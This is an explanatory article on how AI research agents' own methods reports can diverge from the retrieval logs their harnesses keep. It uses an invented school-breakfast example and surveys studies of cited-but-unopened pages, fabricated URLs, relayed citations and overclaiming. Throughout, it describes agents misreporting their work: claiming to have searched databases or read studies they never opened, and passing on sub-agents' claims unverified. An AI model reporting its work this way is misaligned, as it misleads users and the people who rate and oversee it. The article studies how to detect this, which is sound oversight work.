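# An AI's own account of how it searched, and the log of what it did

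## What a methods report and a retrieval log are

A research agent is an AI system that answers a question by searching for sources, reading some of them and writing a synthesis with citations. OpenAI, Perplexity and other companies sell such agents under the name "deep research". One run can leave two records of the search. The model can write a *methods report*, its own account of where it looked, what it read and which sources it left out. The software that runs the model can separately keep a *retrieval log* of every query, every list of results and every page opened, which the model cannot edit. The two records do not always agree, and a reader of the synthesis may have only the methods report.

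### How a research agent works

*Deep Research*, a survey of the field by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), divides an agent's work into planning, question developing, web exploration and report generation. The agent breaks the user's question into sub-goals, turns each sub-goal into search queries, collects and filters the results, and writes the report. The stages overlap in practice, because the evidence from earlier queries shapes the wording of later ones.

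A language model only produces text, so it cannot run a search itself. It writes a structured request, known as a *tool call*, which names a tool and gives its input, such as the search tool and the query "school breakfast attendance trial". The developer's code or the AI company's servers then carry out the request and add the result to the conversation, as Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains. The software that does this is called the *harness* (some authors call it a scaffold). If a request fails, for instance because a site is down, the harness can return a result marked as an error, as Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes, and the model can try again. The number of attempts to open a page can therefore be higher than the number of pages opened.

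Vuong, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *CORE*, which presents a harness built at Qualcomm AI Research, write the loop down formally. At turn $t$ the model receives the context

$$C_t = [I, x, y_0, O_0, \dots, y_{t-1}, O_{t-1}]$$

where $I$ stands for the instructions and tool descriptions, $x$ for the user's question, each $y$ for an earlier output of the model and each $O$ for what the harness returned in response. The model then produces its next output, $y_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid C_t)$, which either requests one or more tool calls or gives the final answer. Every $y$ comes from the model and every $O$ from the harness. If the agent delivers its methods report with the answer, the methods report is part of the last $y$. The retrieval log consists of the tool calls that the harness received and the results that it returned. Nothing in the formula forces the last $y$ to match the earlier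 $O$s. The model generates the sentence "I read 20 studies in full" in the same way as it generates every other sentence in the synthesis.

The contents of an $O$ depend on the harness. CORE compares the query with passages of up to 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), picks up to ten passages, and returns one short snippet from each, with its rank and the document's title. To follow up on something in a snippet, the model can ask for more, and the harness sends an excerpt of at most two consecutive passages. Other harnesses open full documents, and one of CORE's competitors, Tongyi DeepResearch, has a second model summarise each page the agent visits. An *opened page* is one whose content the harness fetched for the model, though the model may not have received all of it. A page that the model saw only as an excerpt in a list of results does not count as opened.

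Larger systems split the work among several agents. In the architecture that *Deep Research of Deep Research* (2026) describes as typical, a lead agent plans the work and assigns tasks, sub-agents search independently and return their findings, and a review agent checks that each claim has a source. The agent that writes up the methods in such a system may not have run any of the searches.

### What a methods section is for

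The human counterpart of an AI's methods report is the methods section of a systematic review, which uses explicit, pre-stated methods to gather and combine the studies on a clearly formulated question. The review's conclusions depend on which studies the search found and which ones the reviewers kept, and readers need the methods section because they cannot tell either from the conclusions alone. *PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration* (Page, Moher and colleagues, 2021), the guide to a widely used 27-item reporting checklist, explains how readers use each item. The database names and search dates help them judge how complete and current the evidence is. The full search strategies let them look for errors and run the searches again. The number of records at each stage, and a list of the near misses with the reason for excluding each one, let them question the selection. *PRISMA-S* (Rethlefsen,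 Kirtley and colleagues, 2021), the extension for literature searches, asks reviewers to paste in every search exactly as they ran it, and warns that readers who cannot reconstruct the search may suspect the reviewers of bias. *PRISMA 2020* (Roever, Page and Moher, 2026) points out that transparent reporting does not by itself ensure rigorous methods or valid findings.

A search string pasted into the authors' own account is in effect a small piece of log, because the reader can rerun it. "Searched PubMed" gives the reader much less to work with, and methods reports by AI systems can easily consist of sentences like that. In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), a research framework for scientists, one component sends questions to Perplexity's deep-research model. The model's answer opens with a summary and the main findings, and also contains a source list, a statement of limitations and a methods report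 in the form of a note on methodology.

The readers of a methods report include *raters*, people or models that judge the synthesis, either for a user or to produce a training signal. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses the broader word "grader", which also covers plain code such as a check for a matching string. For a coding agent, such code can settle a good deal by running the tests. Research is harder to grade, Anthropic notes, since experts may disagree on whether a synthesis is comprehensive and the answer depends on the purpose. The statement "60 studies screened" is not itself evidence of thoroughness, though a rater may be tempted to treat it that way. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent whose last message may state that it has booked the flight, when the outcome to grade is whether a reservation exists in the database. Statements about searching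 need the same kind of check, against the retrieval log.

### What counts as a retrieval log

OpenAI's *Deep research*, a guide for developers, gives a real example in which the model's response is a list of items. Each "web_search_call" item records an action, which may be searching the web, opening a page or searching for text within a page, and a status such as "completed". For a search, it also records the query. The final answer is a separate item that includes the address of each cited page and the position of the citation in the text. A developer can compare the answer with the calls.

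Logs differ in how much they hold and how long they last. OpenAI's *Input Items* lists the results and sources of a web search among the additional fields a developer can request, so a stored log may contain a query without its results. According to OpenAI's guide, its API keeps the data for 30 days when storage is on. For ChatGPT, OpenAI's help page directs organisations that need the details of deep research activity to a compliance interface, which is separate from the chat window where a person reads the finished report.

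A log differs from similar records in who writes it and who can change it. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) applies the authorship half of this test to 5,851 sessions in which software developers worked with coding agents. In each session, the agent writes a plan and a closing self-report, while the harness records each tool call as the agent makes it. The same distinction applies to literature searches, because a research agent also acts through tool calls that a harness executes. The model supplies some of the log's content by choosing the words of its queries, but it cannot add a search that never ran or delete one that did.

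The model's visible reasoning fails the test. In the loop that Vuong and colleagues describe, the reasoning arrives as part of the model's output, next to the tool call. A line of reasoning that reads "I have now checked ERIC" therefore has the same standing as that sentence in the methods report, though it comes earlier. The visible text may also be abridged. Only 11.5% of the coding sessions contained any reasoning, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich consider its median length of 40 characters consistent with summaries rather than the full text. Anthropic defines a transcript as holding the tool calls and intermediate results together with the model's reasoning and other output, so the two kinds of record in it need to be separated.

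Progress panels are harder to classify because one screen can mix log entries with narration. In February 2026, MacRumors (2026) reported on a redesign of deep research in ChatGPT that lets users monitor a run in real time. If a panel of this kind prints each tool call as the harness executes it, the user is seeing part of the log. Sentences that the model composes, such as "Comparing findings across education databases", are narration, even if they appear during the run.

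A search diary is a file in which the model notes what it has searched and read. Such notes are useful because a long run produces more material than the model can easily keep track of. *Incremental Open-Ended Deep Research with Structured Harness* (2026) gives its agents tools for managing files, plans and collected evidence, and the lead agent in *Deep Research of Deep Research* saves its plan to memory. A diary is still the model's own account. The harness logs the act of writing, which shows that the model wrote "read the trial in full" at a certain step, but only a separate entry would show whether the harness fetched the trial. Checking one set of the model's notes against another doesn't help much either. In 535 coding sessions that contained both a structured task list and a prose plan, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found an average overlap of only 0.275 on a scale from 0 to 1. They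 attribute this partly to timing, since agents tend to write the task list early and in broad steps, and the prose plan later and in finer ones.

The other half of the test is who can change the record, and it excludes some records that would pass on authorship alone. If the harness writes a faithful log to a folder where the agent can edit files, the record doesn't qualify, because the agent could rewrite it. A log that the agent can't edit does qualify, although the company that operates the harness could still alter it. Signed records are meant to solve that problem.

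### An invented example: school breakfasts and attendance

The following case and its numbers are invented. A user asks a research agent whether school breakfasts raise attendance. The agent returns a synthesis that cites 14 sources, along with a short methods report, and the harness has kept a log.

| | Methods report | Retrieval log |
|---|---|---|
| Where the agent searched | PubMed, ERIC and Google Scholar | 6 calls to one general web search tool |
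| What it screened | 60 studies | 60 results, covering 44 distinct pages |
| What it read | 20 studies in full | 12 attempts to open a page, of which 9 succeeded |
| What it left out | 6 studies, for weak design | The ninth opened page, which found no effect, is not among the citations |
| What it cites | 14 studies | 8 opened pages, 5 pages that appear only as excerpts, 1 source that appears nowhere |

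The methods report is false, but a rater who checks its arithmetic (20 − 6 = 14) and counts the citations will find nothing wrong.

PubMed indexes biomedical literature and ERIC indexes research on education, and the agent queried neither of them directly. This matters to the user because databases hold different articles and index them differently, which is why Rethlefsen and colleagues want authors to name each one. The mention of ERIC suggests coverage of education research that this search did not have. The figure of 60 is the number of results in the log, not the number of studies, and 16 of those results were repeats. Page and colleagues distinguish the *record* (a title or abstract in an index), the *report* (a document) and the *study* (the investigation). One study may produce several documents, so the remaining 44 pages might cover fewer than 44 studies.

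The model's claim to have read 20 studies in full cannot be true of this run, because the harness delivered only 9 pages. The model also says it rejected six studies for weak design, but it can have read the full text of at most one of them, because it cited all but one of the pages it opened. The study on that uncited page is the one that found no effect. Its design may have been weak, and the log doesn't show whether it was, but a user deciding whether to fund breakfasts would want to know that the study exists.

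The synthesis might still be right. Breakfasts may raise attendance, and an excerpt can contain the result the model cites the page for. The source missing from the log could be a real paper that the model recalled from its training. But the methods report gives the user more reason to trust the synthesis than the search did.

An example made up for illustration cannot show how methods reports and logs diverge in real systems, or how often. When they diverge, a rater has to decide which to trust, and the answer may depend on whether the divergence concerns a query, a reading or a reason for exclusion. The user in the example has also, so far, trusted the log without checking it. It is still an open question what the log would have to contain, and who would have to vouch for it, before an outsider could verify it.

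## What a retrieval log shows about queries, reading and citations

To check a statement such as "I read 20 studies in full", a rater has to break "read" down into events that a harness can record. The harness can record whether a search returned a page, whether the model saw a short excerpt of it, whether the harness opened it, how much of its text reached the model's context, and whether the synthesis cited it. An agent can cite a page it never opened, or open a page and receive only a fraction of the text.

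### Degrees of contact with a source

| Degree of contact | Log field that shows it | What a missing entry proves, if the log is complete |
|---|---|---|
| Returned by a search | The list of results for each query | No search in this run found the page |
| Shown as an excerpt | The text returned with each result | The model got at most a title and an address from the search |
| Opened | The request for the page, with its status and time | The harness did not fetch the page |
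| Present in the context | The text that the harness passed to the model | The model did not have the page's words in front of it during this run |
| Cited | The address and position of each citation | The synthesis does not credit the page, although the page may still have influenced it |

The condition in the last column matters because, if the developer never asked for the lists of results, a page's absence from the log is no evidence that the searches missed it. Even a complete log covers only one run. If it has no entry for a famous trial, the model did not read the trial in that run but may still know of it from training.

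The text of the queries comes before any of these degrees and is often the most informative part of a log. It shows which terms the agent tried. If no query in the school breakfast run contains the word "absenteeism", the agent never searched for it, however thorough the methods report sounds. In Agent Ecosystem Testing's *ChatGPT-interpreted vs Raw*, a write-up of a small test of OpenAI's search tool, GPT-4o added "2023" to its queries although the test ran in March 2026. One of those queries asked for the latest developments in EU AI regulation. A methods report on that run could truthfully have said "I searched for the latest developments", and only the query text would have shown that the search specified a year three years in the past. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may not add outdated years.

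A log can also distinguish a search that found nothing from one that failed. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a search without matches returns an empty list, while a failed search returns an error code, for example because the agent has reached its search limit. An agent might write "I found no trials from Africa" after either result, but only the empty list supports that statement. Anthropic's servers return the web's general success code (200) even when the search fails, and put the error inside the response. So a harness that stored only the general code would record a failed search as a successful one.

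A log can also record that a page failed to open. In Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, the record of a successful fetch contains the address the model requested, the title, the text and the time of retrieval. If the tool cannot reach the site, it returns an error code instead of the text. The documentation for ExOpenAI, a third-party programming library, lists "failed" as a possible status for a web search call made with OpenAI's tool.

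Anthropic explains that a newer version of the fetch tool lets Claude save tokens by writing code that filters out seemingly irrelevant content before the rest of the page reaches its context. A successful fetch therefore no longer shows that the model saw any particular paragraph. A filter may keep the sentence with the headline result but drop the section on limitations. The log can establish what was in the model's context only if it contains the text that remained after filtering.

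The time of retrieval is useful because pages change. OpenAI lets developers restrict its search tool to cached or indexed copies of pages, which may be older than the live versions. A rater who opens a cited page weeks later and can't find the quoted figure doesn't know whether the model got it wrong or the site's owner edited the page. The rater could find out from the retrieved text, or could at least use the time of retrieval to work out which version to look for.

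### The 14 citations in the school breakfast example

On this scale, the agent in the invented example opened 8 of the 14 sources it cited and saw only excerpts of 5. The log has no record of the agent encountering the remaining source.

The methods report has some basis for saying that the AI "read" the eight pages it opened, but "in full" needs more evidence. A rater can't accept "in full" for any of them unless the log records whether the harness cut the page short or passed on a summary instead.

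The five pages seen only as excerpts are harder to judge. An excerpt may well contain the sentence that the synthesis relies on, such as "attendance rose by two percentage points", and if the log holds the excerpt, a rater can check this in a minute. A few lines are less likely to also give the sample size, how the researchers assigned schools to the programme and what happened in the second year. So if the synthesis describes one of these five as "a well-designed trial", the agent probably had no means of judging that.

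The three failed attempts to open a page might have been for some of these five sources. If so, the agent tried to read a source, couldn't, and cited it anyway. The addresses in the failed requests would show whether that happened. A reader of the synthesis would want to know, and the agent could easily have disclosed it in its methods report with a phrase such as "abstract only".

The remaining source appears nowhere in the log. It could be a real paper the model recalled from training, an invented one, or one described in one of the eight pages the model opened. The sections below on fabricated addresses and relayed citations discuss the different checks these possibilities require.

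### How often agents cite pages they never opened

Readers are likely to take a citation as a sign that the writer has read the source. The companies that sell AI search tools do not promise this. OpenAI describes the citations in its answers as links to URLs found in the search results, and the model may not have opened those pages. This leaves open how often a model has read the sources it cites.

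*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) provides the most direct measurement. Seven systems wrote cited reports on 125 questions from four sets, the largest of which, ResearcherBench, has 65 questions about AI research. For six of the systems, the researchers compared the links in each report with the record of the run. Four of the seven were general models from OpenAI and Anthropic with web search, two were the open research agents DR Tulu and QUEST, and the seventh was Google's Gemini Deep Research.

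| System | Cited links opened, ResearcherBench | Range across the four sets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.2% (95 of 496) | 8.9–19.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.7% (169 of 611) | 16.1–30.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.3% (34 of 1,458) | 1.1–3.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.9% (12 of 1,277) | 0.2–2.3% |
| DR Tulu | 0.5% (5 of 1,082) | 0–0.5% |
| QUEST | 73.8% (217 of 294) | 29.4–73.8% |
| Gemini Deep Research | Not measurable | Not measurable |

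On ResearcherBench, Luna opened about 19% of the links it cited, and in 45 of its 65 reports it opened none of the pages it cited. It worked almost entirely from search excerpts with a median length of 585 characters, or roughly a hundred words. The breakfast agent opened a larger share of its sources, 8 of 14 (57%).

The figures do not all measure the same thing, because Singha Roy and colleagues had to identify opened links from what each provider made visible. They first merged different addresses for the same document, such as the abstract and the PDF of a preprint, and counted each cited link once per question set. They counted a link as opened if the system retrieved the page in any form while it worked. For Luna and Sol, they looked in the returned search results for a header that marks the content of an opened page. For the two Claude models, they counted successful uses of the separate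 fetch tool.

The Claude figures are much harder to interpret than the OpenAI ones because Anthropic's search tool returns page content in encrypted form, so the researchers could not see how much of a page the model received from the search alone. It might have been two sentences or most of an article. The 2.3% for Sonnet 5 is the share of cited pages that the model went on to fetch in full, so it does not show that Sonnet 5 read less of its sources than Luna did.

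QUEST's high share is misleading in the other direction, because the harness opened 74% of the cited links but the model that wrote the report saw only extracts from them. When QUEST visits a page, it states a goal for the visit. A second model (GPT-5-mini) then reads the page and returns selected evidence and a short summary, both chosen to fit that goal. An extract chosen to answer "what evidence is there that breakfasts raise attendance?" may leave out the evidence that they don't.

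The results may not fully carry over to other products or prompts. Singha Roy and colleagues ran the OpenAI and Anthropic models through the companies' APIs and used a short prompt to ask for a structured report with citations. The companies' deep research products may open more pages, and an instruction to open every source before citing it might change the figures a good deal.

To test whether it matters if the agent opens the page, Singha Roy and colleagues gave Luna and Sonnet 5 the full text of the documents each model had cited in its earlier reports, turned web search off, and asked for the reports again. An AI judge scored the main conclusions from 1 (a fair summary of the evidence in the cited documents) to 5 (fundamentally misleading), with 3 meaning that an important qualification is missing. The judge was within one point of a human annotator on 93% of a sample of 73 conclusions.

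Full text alone helped only modestly, moving Luna's average from 1.95 to 1.80 and Sonnet 5's from 2.54 to 2.38. Instructions to match each conclusion to the strength of the sources, without the full text, brought the averages to 1.88 and 2.23. Combining the two helped far more than either alone, reducing the share of conclusions that scored 3 or higher from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. A model is thus at a disadvantage when it doesn't open a page, since it can't report limitations it hasn't read. But even if a log shows that the model opened every cited page, the synthesis may not represent those pages fairly.

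A longer log can come with worse citations. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which the maximum number of tool calls for two models was raised from 2 to 150, and an AI judge checked whether each cited page supported the facts attributed to it. The share of citations that passed fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The paper suggests that models get worse at matching facts to pages as material piles up. It is hard to say from two models how general the effect is, but a rater who rewards an agent for making 150 calls could be rewarding worse citations.

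### Addresses that lead nowhere

Some cited pages have never existed. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the web addresses in answers to 100 research queries in English and Chinese. If an address returned an error, they looked it up in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They classed the address as stale if the archive had a copy, meaning that the page had once existed, and as fabricated if it did not.

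By this definition, deep research agents fabricated 10.7% of the addresses they gave, against 4.8% for models that answer after a simpler web search. The first figure pools only two agents, Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research at 13.3% and OpenAI's deep research agent at 3.5%. It is closer to Gemini's rate because Gemini supplied nearly three quarters of the addresses. OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than the average for the simpler systems, which ranged individually from 3.0% to 8.8%. These results are hard to generalize to all deep research agents, and the models date mostly from 2025.

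A weakness of the definition is that it would count a real page as fabricated if the page disappeared before the Wayback Machine copied it. Rao and colleagues describe their rates as conservative lower bounds, partly because they left out pages that block automated visitors. But counting lost pages as fabricated raises the rates, and it isn't clear that the two errors cancel out.

A more direct test is to look for the cited address among the search results and opened pages in the retrieval log. A real paper that the model recalled from training passes the archive test but fails this one, because no search returned it. A page that has since gone offline may fail a check for working links, but the log still shows that the search tool returned it. About two thirds of the dead addresses from OpenAI's agent had archived copies. Rao and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent had retrieved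 them from a partly outdated search index, but with the log they could have checked directly whether it had retrieved them.

Rao and colleagues also guess that OpenAI's agent fabricated fewer addresses because it was restricted to citing pages it visited while browsing, but they couldn't test this without access to the system's internals. Later measurements by Singha Roy and colleagues suggest that OpenAI doesn't apply this rule to its newer models when developers use them with web search, because Luna and Sol mostly cite pages they haven't opened. A looser rule that lets the model cite any address a search returned would fit both sets of results. It would also be simple to enforce. The harness could flag any address in the finished synthesis that isn't in the log, provided it treats different addresses for the same document as equal.

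Another remedy is to let the model check its own links. Rao and colleagues built a tool that tests whether an address works and whether the archive has a copy, and gave it to three models on 435 questions. The share of addresses that the tool identified as dead fell below 1% for all three models, from 16.0% for GPT-5.1, although the tool could not classify between 10% and 20% of addresses. This repair is useful, but it complicates the use of citations as evidence of reading, because replacing a dead link with a working one shows that a page exists without showing that the model took anything from it.

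AI models are better at providing working links than at citing pages that support their claims. Onweller and colleagues tested 11 proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. At least 94% of the links worked for every model, but the share of citations whose page supported the stated facts ranged from 39% to 77%. A reader who clicks on a few citations and finds real, relevant pages therefore still knows little about whether those pages support the stated facts.

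### Citations relayed through another source

An agent can also take a claim from one document and credit another. Ouilhet Olmos (2026), in *The Interface Is Downstream*, found this in Alicia, a personal agent he built to work with his own notes. In one answer, Alicia stated that courage requires vulnerability, because a person has to feel the body's fear signal rather than suppress it, and cited a note on a book by the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio. For that answer, the harness had retrieved a synthesis that Alicia had written earlier, which made the claim and linked to the Damasio note, but it had not retrieved the note itself. Alicia repeated the claim and kept the link but left out the synthesis. The note contained little more than the book's details and a general remark about feeling and self-knowledge, and it didn't mention courage.

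Ouilhet Olmos then had a reviewer classify 33 citations from a pilot with two versions of a small model. A citation counted as relayed if the harness had not retrieved the credited source but had retrieved a document that led to it and supplied at least part of the claim. The reviewer classed 20 citations as relayed, 12 as direct and 1 as unclear. The retrieved document supplied the whole claim in 16 of the 20 relayed citations and part of it in the other 4.

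The reviewer also compared most of the claims with an excerpt from the credited source. Among the relayed citations, the source fully supported the claim in 2 cases, partly in 7 and not at all in 6, and nobody checked the other 5. Of the 12 direct citations, 5 also had no support in the excerpt. This is a very small pilot on one private system, with data that outsiders can't examine and one reviewer whose judgments nobody has checked. Ouilhet Olmos notes that it cannot show how often the problem occurs elsewhere. It does establish that the problem exists, and readers can follow the Damasio case from start to finish in the excerpts he printed.

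The same thing could happen on the web. For example, an agent might open a news article about a trial of school breakfasts, take the result from the article and cite the trial. Naming the trial helps the reader see where the result originally came from. But if the journalist left out that the effect appeared only in the poorest schools, the agent's synthesis will leave it out too, and the citation will make it look as though the agent had checked the trial. In systems with several agents, an agent can pass on errors from a sub-agent's summary in the same way.

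When a citation is relayed, the harness never opened the credited source, but it did open a page that names the source and contains the claim. The fourteenth citation in the breakfast example may have been relayed. A rater can check by searching the text of the opened pages for the missing paper's title, but if the log holds only addresses, the rater can't tell a relayed citation from a paper recalled from training.

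Automatic citation counts can miss honest attribution. In another answer, Alicia opened with "according to the vault's synthesis" (in Spanish) before naming the sources that the synthesis credited, which honestly told the reader where the claim had come from. Ouilhet Olmos's audit software recorded zero citations for that answer because it counted only links in brackets. A rater or training signal that rewarded the number of citations would have favoured a misleading answer with more links in brackets.

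### What outsiders can see

The checks above assume that the rater has a full log. Outsiders may get less, depending on the provider and sometimes on which of the provider's interfaces the developer uses.

Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, wanted to collect the user's question, the answer, the citations and the source addresses from each commercial system they tested. The providers' APIs did not supply all of these, so the researchers wrote scripts that operated the websites through a browser. The scripts recovered the finished answers and the lists of sources that the websites displayed. The systems often listed many links that they never cited, which the researchers say creates a false impression of validation. On the scale above, a link in such a list shows little more than that the system found the page.

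OpenAI's main interface for new projects, the Responses API, gives developers a lot of information about searches, but the record can still be misleading. A search entry "usually (but not always)" includes the queries. Developers can request the complete list of addresses, which OpenAI describes as everything the model "consulted", but the list can include pages the model saw only as search results. Developers who use the older Chat Completions interface cannot get the complete list.

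Singha Roy and colleagues found that many of the page openings by Luna and Sol did not appear as separate actions. The pages' content appeared inside the results of other calls, so counting only the listed actions would have missed about three quarters of the openings. A rater who relied on those actions might wrongly accuse a model of overclaiming, so it is safer to check the returned text.

Agent Ecosystem Testing recorded how many sources a model claimed to have used and how many a search returned, but not for the same runs, so its results can't show how far a model's own count departs from the log. According to its *Methodology*, the self-reports came from GPT-4o mini Search Preview through Chat Completions, where nobody could see the list of sources, and the returned counts came from GPT-4o through OpenAI's Responses API. In one self-report, the model claimed 10 sources and gave one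 citation, and in another it claimed 12 distinct sources and again gave one citation. Agent Ecosystem Testing calls these self-reported counts unreliable, and they may be, but a model that gives one citation may have received more than one source, and even the claim of 12 could have been correct. The Responses API returned 12 sources for every ordinary search, even when the testers changed how much search context the model received. That count probably reflects a setting of the tool, so a rater can't use it to judge how hard the model looked.

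With Anthropic's search tool, the developer sees each query and the address, title and age of each result. The text of the results arrives encrypted, and the developer has to send it back unchanged if the conversation continues. Only Anthropic's servers can decrypt it, so an outsider can confirm that a search returned a page but cannot read the excerpt the model received. Each citation includes up to 150 characters of the cited text, or about one sentence, which is enough to check a figure but rarely enough to check whether the next sentence qualified it.

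A log can also lack searches that took place because of a developer's settings. When Claude searches from within code that filters the results, the response includes the completed searches and their results by default, but Anthropic offers a setting that drops them for developers who don't need the raw material. A rater has to know about this setting before treating a missing search as proof of an overclaim.

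Google's Gemini Deep Research gives outsiders the least evidence of how it searched. Google's *Gemini Deep Research agent* describes how a developer starts the job, lets it run in the background and checks back for the result. The sample code in Google's *Gemini Deep Research Agent* requests summaries of the model's thinking and takes the report from the last item in a list of steps. However, Singha Roy and colleagues received only the final report and its citation links, with no record of browsing or tool use, so their table has no figure for Gemini. Summaries of thinking would not replace that record, because they are the model's own account. A rater with a Gemini report obtained this way can test whether the links work and whether the pages support the claims, but cannot tell which pages the agent opened.

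In systems with several agents, a log can be incomplete even when the provider hides nothing. If sub-agents do the searching and the harness keeps a separate log for each agent, the lead agent's log contains their findings but not their searches. A rater who receives only that log could conclude that the agents cited 14 pages without opening any, when the sub-agents had opened them all. The developer has to supply the sub-agents' logs too, and a way to match each one to the task the lead agent assigned.

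## Why a model's account of its search can be wrong

A harness prints log entries that it stored during the run, while a model writes its methods report as new text, using its context and patterns learned in training. If a run made six search calls and all of them are still in the context, the model can count them and report six, but it may also write a wrong number without counting.

A wrong number in a model's account may be a real number attached to the wrong thing. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, examined papers in which AI agents described their own computer experiments, and checked 256 numerical claims by hand against the files the agents left behind. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in those files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. The "60 studies" in the school breakfast example is a similar error, because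 the search tool did return 60 results. A rater who looks for the number 60 in the log will find it and may accept the claim. In Alfaqeeh and colleagues' data, this kind of check accepted 87–95% of the misattributed numbers.

Other errors have more specific causes, and the evidence is much stronger for some of these causes than for others. Most of it comes from coding, office and browser tasks, so applying it to literature searches takes some inference.

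### Early steps missing from the context

A long search can exceed the amount of text a model can take in at once. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) describes the usual remedy, called compaction. When the history has filled most of the available space (usually 90–95%), the harness prompts the model to summarise its progress, then starts a fresh context with the summary in place of the older history. Some harnesses also clear old tool calls. After compaction, a research agent has to describe its first searches from the summary, although the harness's log may still contain them.

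*KVMem* (2026) states the problem formally. Let $H_1$ and $H_2$ be two different histories and let $C$ stand for compaction. Because compaction discards information, there can be cases in which

$$C(H_1) = C(H_2), \quad H_1 \neq H_2.$$

Suppose that in one search history, the agent opened a paper on a school breakfast trial and read it. In another, the page failed to load, and the agent took the result from a search excerpt. If both are summarized as "trial found a two-point rise in attendance", a model that has only the summary cannot tell which one happened, so it can honestly write only that it doesn't know whether it read the paper.

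Summaries can also include material that was never in the history. In *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, Min and Chen (2026) studied 667 summaries that the agent framework OpenClaw produced during tasks in simulated phone and web apps. A judge model checked whether each entry had a source in the apps' outputs or in the previous summary. It found no source for 3.4% of the entries for exact identifiers, 21.0% of recorded decisions and 67.7% of open tasks. The judge was strict, so the true shares are probably lower. The prompts used to generate these summaries are partly responsible. Of 29 such prompts from widely used agent systems, 21 included instructions to record decisions or next steps as well as facts, and the agent that resumes work afterwards cannot distinguish these from the facts.

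These unsupported entries affected what the agents did. In 29 of 35 failed runs, the failing action carried out a specific entry in the summary, and the apps' outputs supported only 4 of those 29 entries. In one case, a user wanted to send a friend the film titles the friend had asked for. In the summary, this became an instruction to send "the comma-separated movie list", and the agent sent every title it had found.

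Such entries could also corrupt an agent's account of its work, though Min and Chen did not test this. For example, if a summary contains the open task "check ERIC for further trials", the model might later write that it checked ERIC. The results for identifiers are more encouraging. They suggest that titles and addresses may survive compaction better than the record of what the agent did with them.

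Agents can also lose track of whether they have finished. In *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) took runs that had reached their last step and sampled the model's next action ten times from each version of the history. Under the tightest context limit, the model ended the task in 66.6% of samples with the full history, 44.6% with the summary, and 77.2% with just the most recent steps and no summary. The experiments do not fully separate the possible reasons, which include lost information, a distorted picture of progress and poor use of what the summary kept.

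There is direct evidence that compaction causes errors, but it concerns agents' actions more than their reports. Compaction cannot explain all false reports, because agents also make false claims about short tasks. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked coding agents to review sets of files that fitted within every model's context window. The agents still often claimed to have reviewed files they had never opened.

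### Wording borrowed from published methods sections

Systematic reviews describe their searches in standard phrases, such as "we searched PubMed, ERIC and Google Scholar" or "two reviewers independently screened all abstracts". A model has probably seen thousands of these sentences in training. When a user asks for a methods report, the model may write the usual sentence whether or not it took the step. This could be why the breakfast agent's report mentions ERIC.

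This explanation is conjecture, with only indirect support. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a model might accurately call itself "a transformer-based language model" without inspecting its own architecture, because its developers trained it to say so. Self-descriptions can therefore come from training, and they can be false or true by luck.

*Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) reports a test in which some agents produced the correct output even though they lacked the tools the task required. In 91 of the 100 such cases that the researchers checked by hand, the agent went straight to a final answer without calling any of the required tools. One possible reason is that the models had memorised outputs or patterns of execution from public datasets. But the test concerned answers, and a model that recalls an answer may not recall a description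 of how someone reached it.

Researchers could test the effect of borrowed wording more directly. They could ask the same agent, after the same search, for a methods section in the style of a systematic review and for a plain list of its actions, and then compare both with the log. If the methods section contained more false statements, and those statements resembled the standard phrases of systematic reviews, borrowed wording would be a likely cause.

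### Reports written at the wrong moment

A model's report can be wrong because the situation changed after the action it describes. In one developer's test, a browser agent based on Llama-3.3-70B had to log in to a practice website. After it entered the username and password and clicked the login button, a "Logout" link appeared, which the agent correctly took as a sign that it had logged in. It then clicked that link and logged itself out. In its final report, the agent wrote that the "Login" link was present, "indicating a successful login".

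The agent read the page correctly both times, but by the end the page no longer showed the result of the login. The developer noticed the failure only because separate software checked the final state of the page. This is direct evidence of the problem, but it comes from one older model on one site. Another model, Mistral Small, stopped as soon as the "Logout" link appeared. A research agent could make a similar mistake if it deleted some files from its notes folder as duplicates, or saved search excerpts there, and then counted the files to find out how many studies it had read.

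A model can also report the result of an action before the action has run. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined 469 failed runs of commercial models in which no tool call took place. In 462 of them, the model had written a request for an action and a final answer in the same output. The harness prioritized the final answer and ended the run without carrying out the action, so the answer contained a predicted result. The equivalent in a literature search would be a model that requests a search of ERIC and, in the same output, writes that ERIC contains no relevant trials.

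The harness is partly responsible for this error. One model, Qwen2.5-14B, made tool calls in 61% of runs with this harness and in 93.5% with an interface designed for tool calls. A developer could prevent the error by making the harness reject any final answer that comes with an unexecuted request.

### Claims passed on from sub-agents

A lead agent that leaves the searching to sub-agents may know what they did only from their reports, such as "searched ERIC, no relevant trials". Anthropic has acknowledged that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them", as Smyth and colleagues note. In Smyth and colleagues' experiment, Claude models that had to delegate opened all the files more often than those that had to work alone. But when a review remained incomplete, the delegating models were more likely to mislead the user about it.

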